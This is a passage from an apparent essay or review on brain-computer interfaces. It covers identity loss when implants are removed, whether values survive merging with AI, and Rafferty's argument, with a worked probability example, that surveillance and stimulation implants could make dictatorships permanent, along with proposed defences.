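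This answers the worry about adding things, but not the worry about a device overwriting what was already there. It also makes removing a device more serious. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe an Australian woman with epilepsy whose implant predicted her seizures. When the company collapsed and she lost the device, she said it was like "taking away a part of me", and she later sued for loss of identity and autonomy. An AI that shared in all her thinking could be even harder to give up than an implant that only gave her predictions, and its maker would have great power over her.

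For AI safety, whether the manager's values survive matters more than whether she does. A merged being that is strictly someone new could still guide the AI as she would have, if it cares about what she cared about. The manager herself couldn't do this if she survived but the AI had changed her values. Schneider's argument gives the manager a reason to refuse the implant for her own sake, even if merging would make AI safer for everyone else.

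### Implants and permanent dictatorship

A government could also use write access to suppress dissent. Rafferty thinks BCIs could make totalitarian rule permanent (niplav cites an earlier version of this argument as "Jack 2020"). A dictatorship can fall to a popular revolt, a coup or an invasion. Recording implants would reveal opponents who hide their views, and stimulating implants could punish disloyal thoughts or prevent the anger behind them. This would guard against revolts and coups, while nuclear weapons would deter invaders.

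Rafferty then argues that free countries would disappear one by one, because they would still sometimes become dictatorships, as they do now, but dictatorships would never become free. For example, suppose a free country has a 20% chance of becoming a dictatorship in any century, and a dictatorship has a 40% chance of becoming free. In the long run, about 67% of countries are free. If implants cut the 40% chance to 2%, the share of free countries falls to 9%, so most countries would end up as dictatorships even if dictatorships occasionally became free.

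This requires far better devices than anyone has. The state would need implants that recognise and change political opinions, and it would have to put these implants into nearly everyone, including people who resist. Rafferty's claim that such surveillance would detect dissent without fail goes well beyond what current decoders can do. However, a regime could manage with worse devices if it were willing to punish loyal citizens by mistake.

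Rafferty considers several defences. Countries could ban or stigmatise non-medical implants, but governments often drop such protections in a crisis. Companies could try to satisfy customers with devices that only read brain activity and need no surgery, though this might increase demand for more powerful ones. Hackers or an electromagnetic pulse could disable a dictator's implants, but either could also harm patients who depend on implants.

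The danger would be greatest if people had already chosen to have the implants. *Superintelligence Superintimate* points out that many implants rely on wireless connections and software updates, which attackers could use to change the stimulation. A government that controlled the updates could do the same to everyone with an implant at once, without operating on anyone. Musk, by contrast, hopes that linking billions of people to AI would keep any one person from seizing control.
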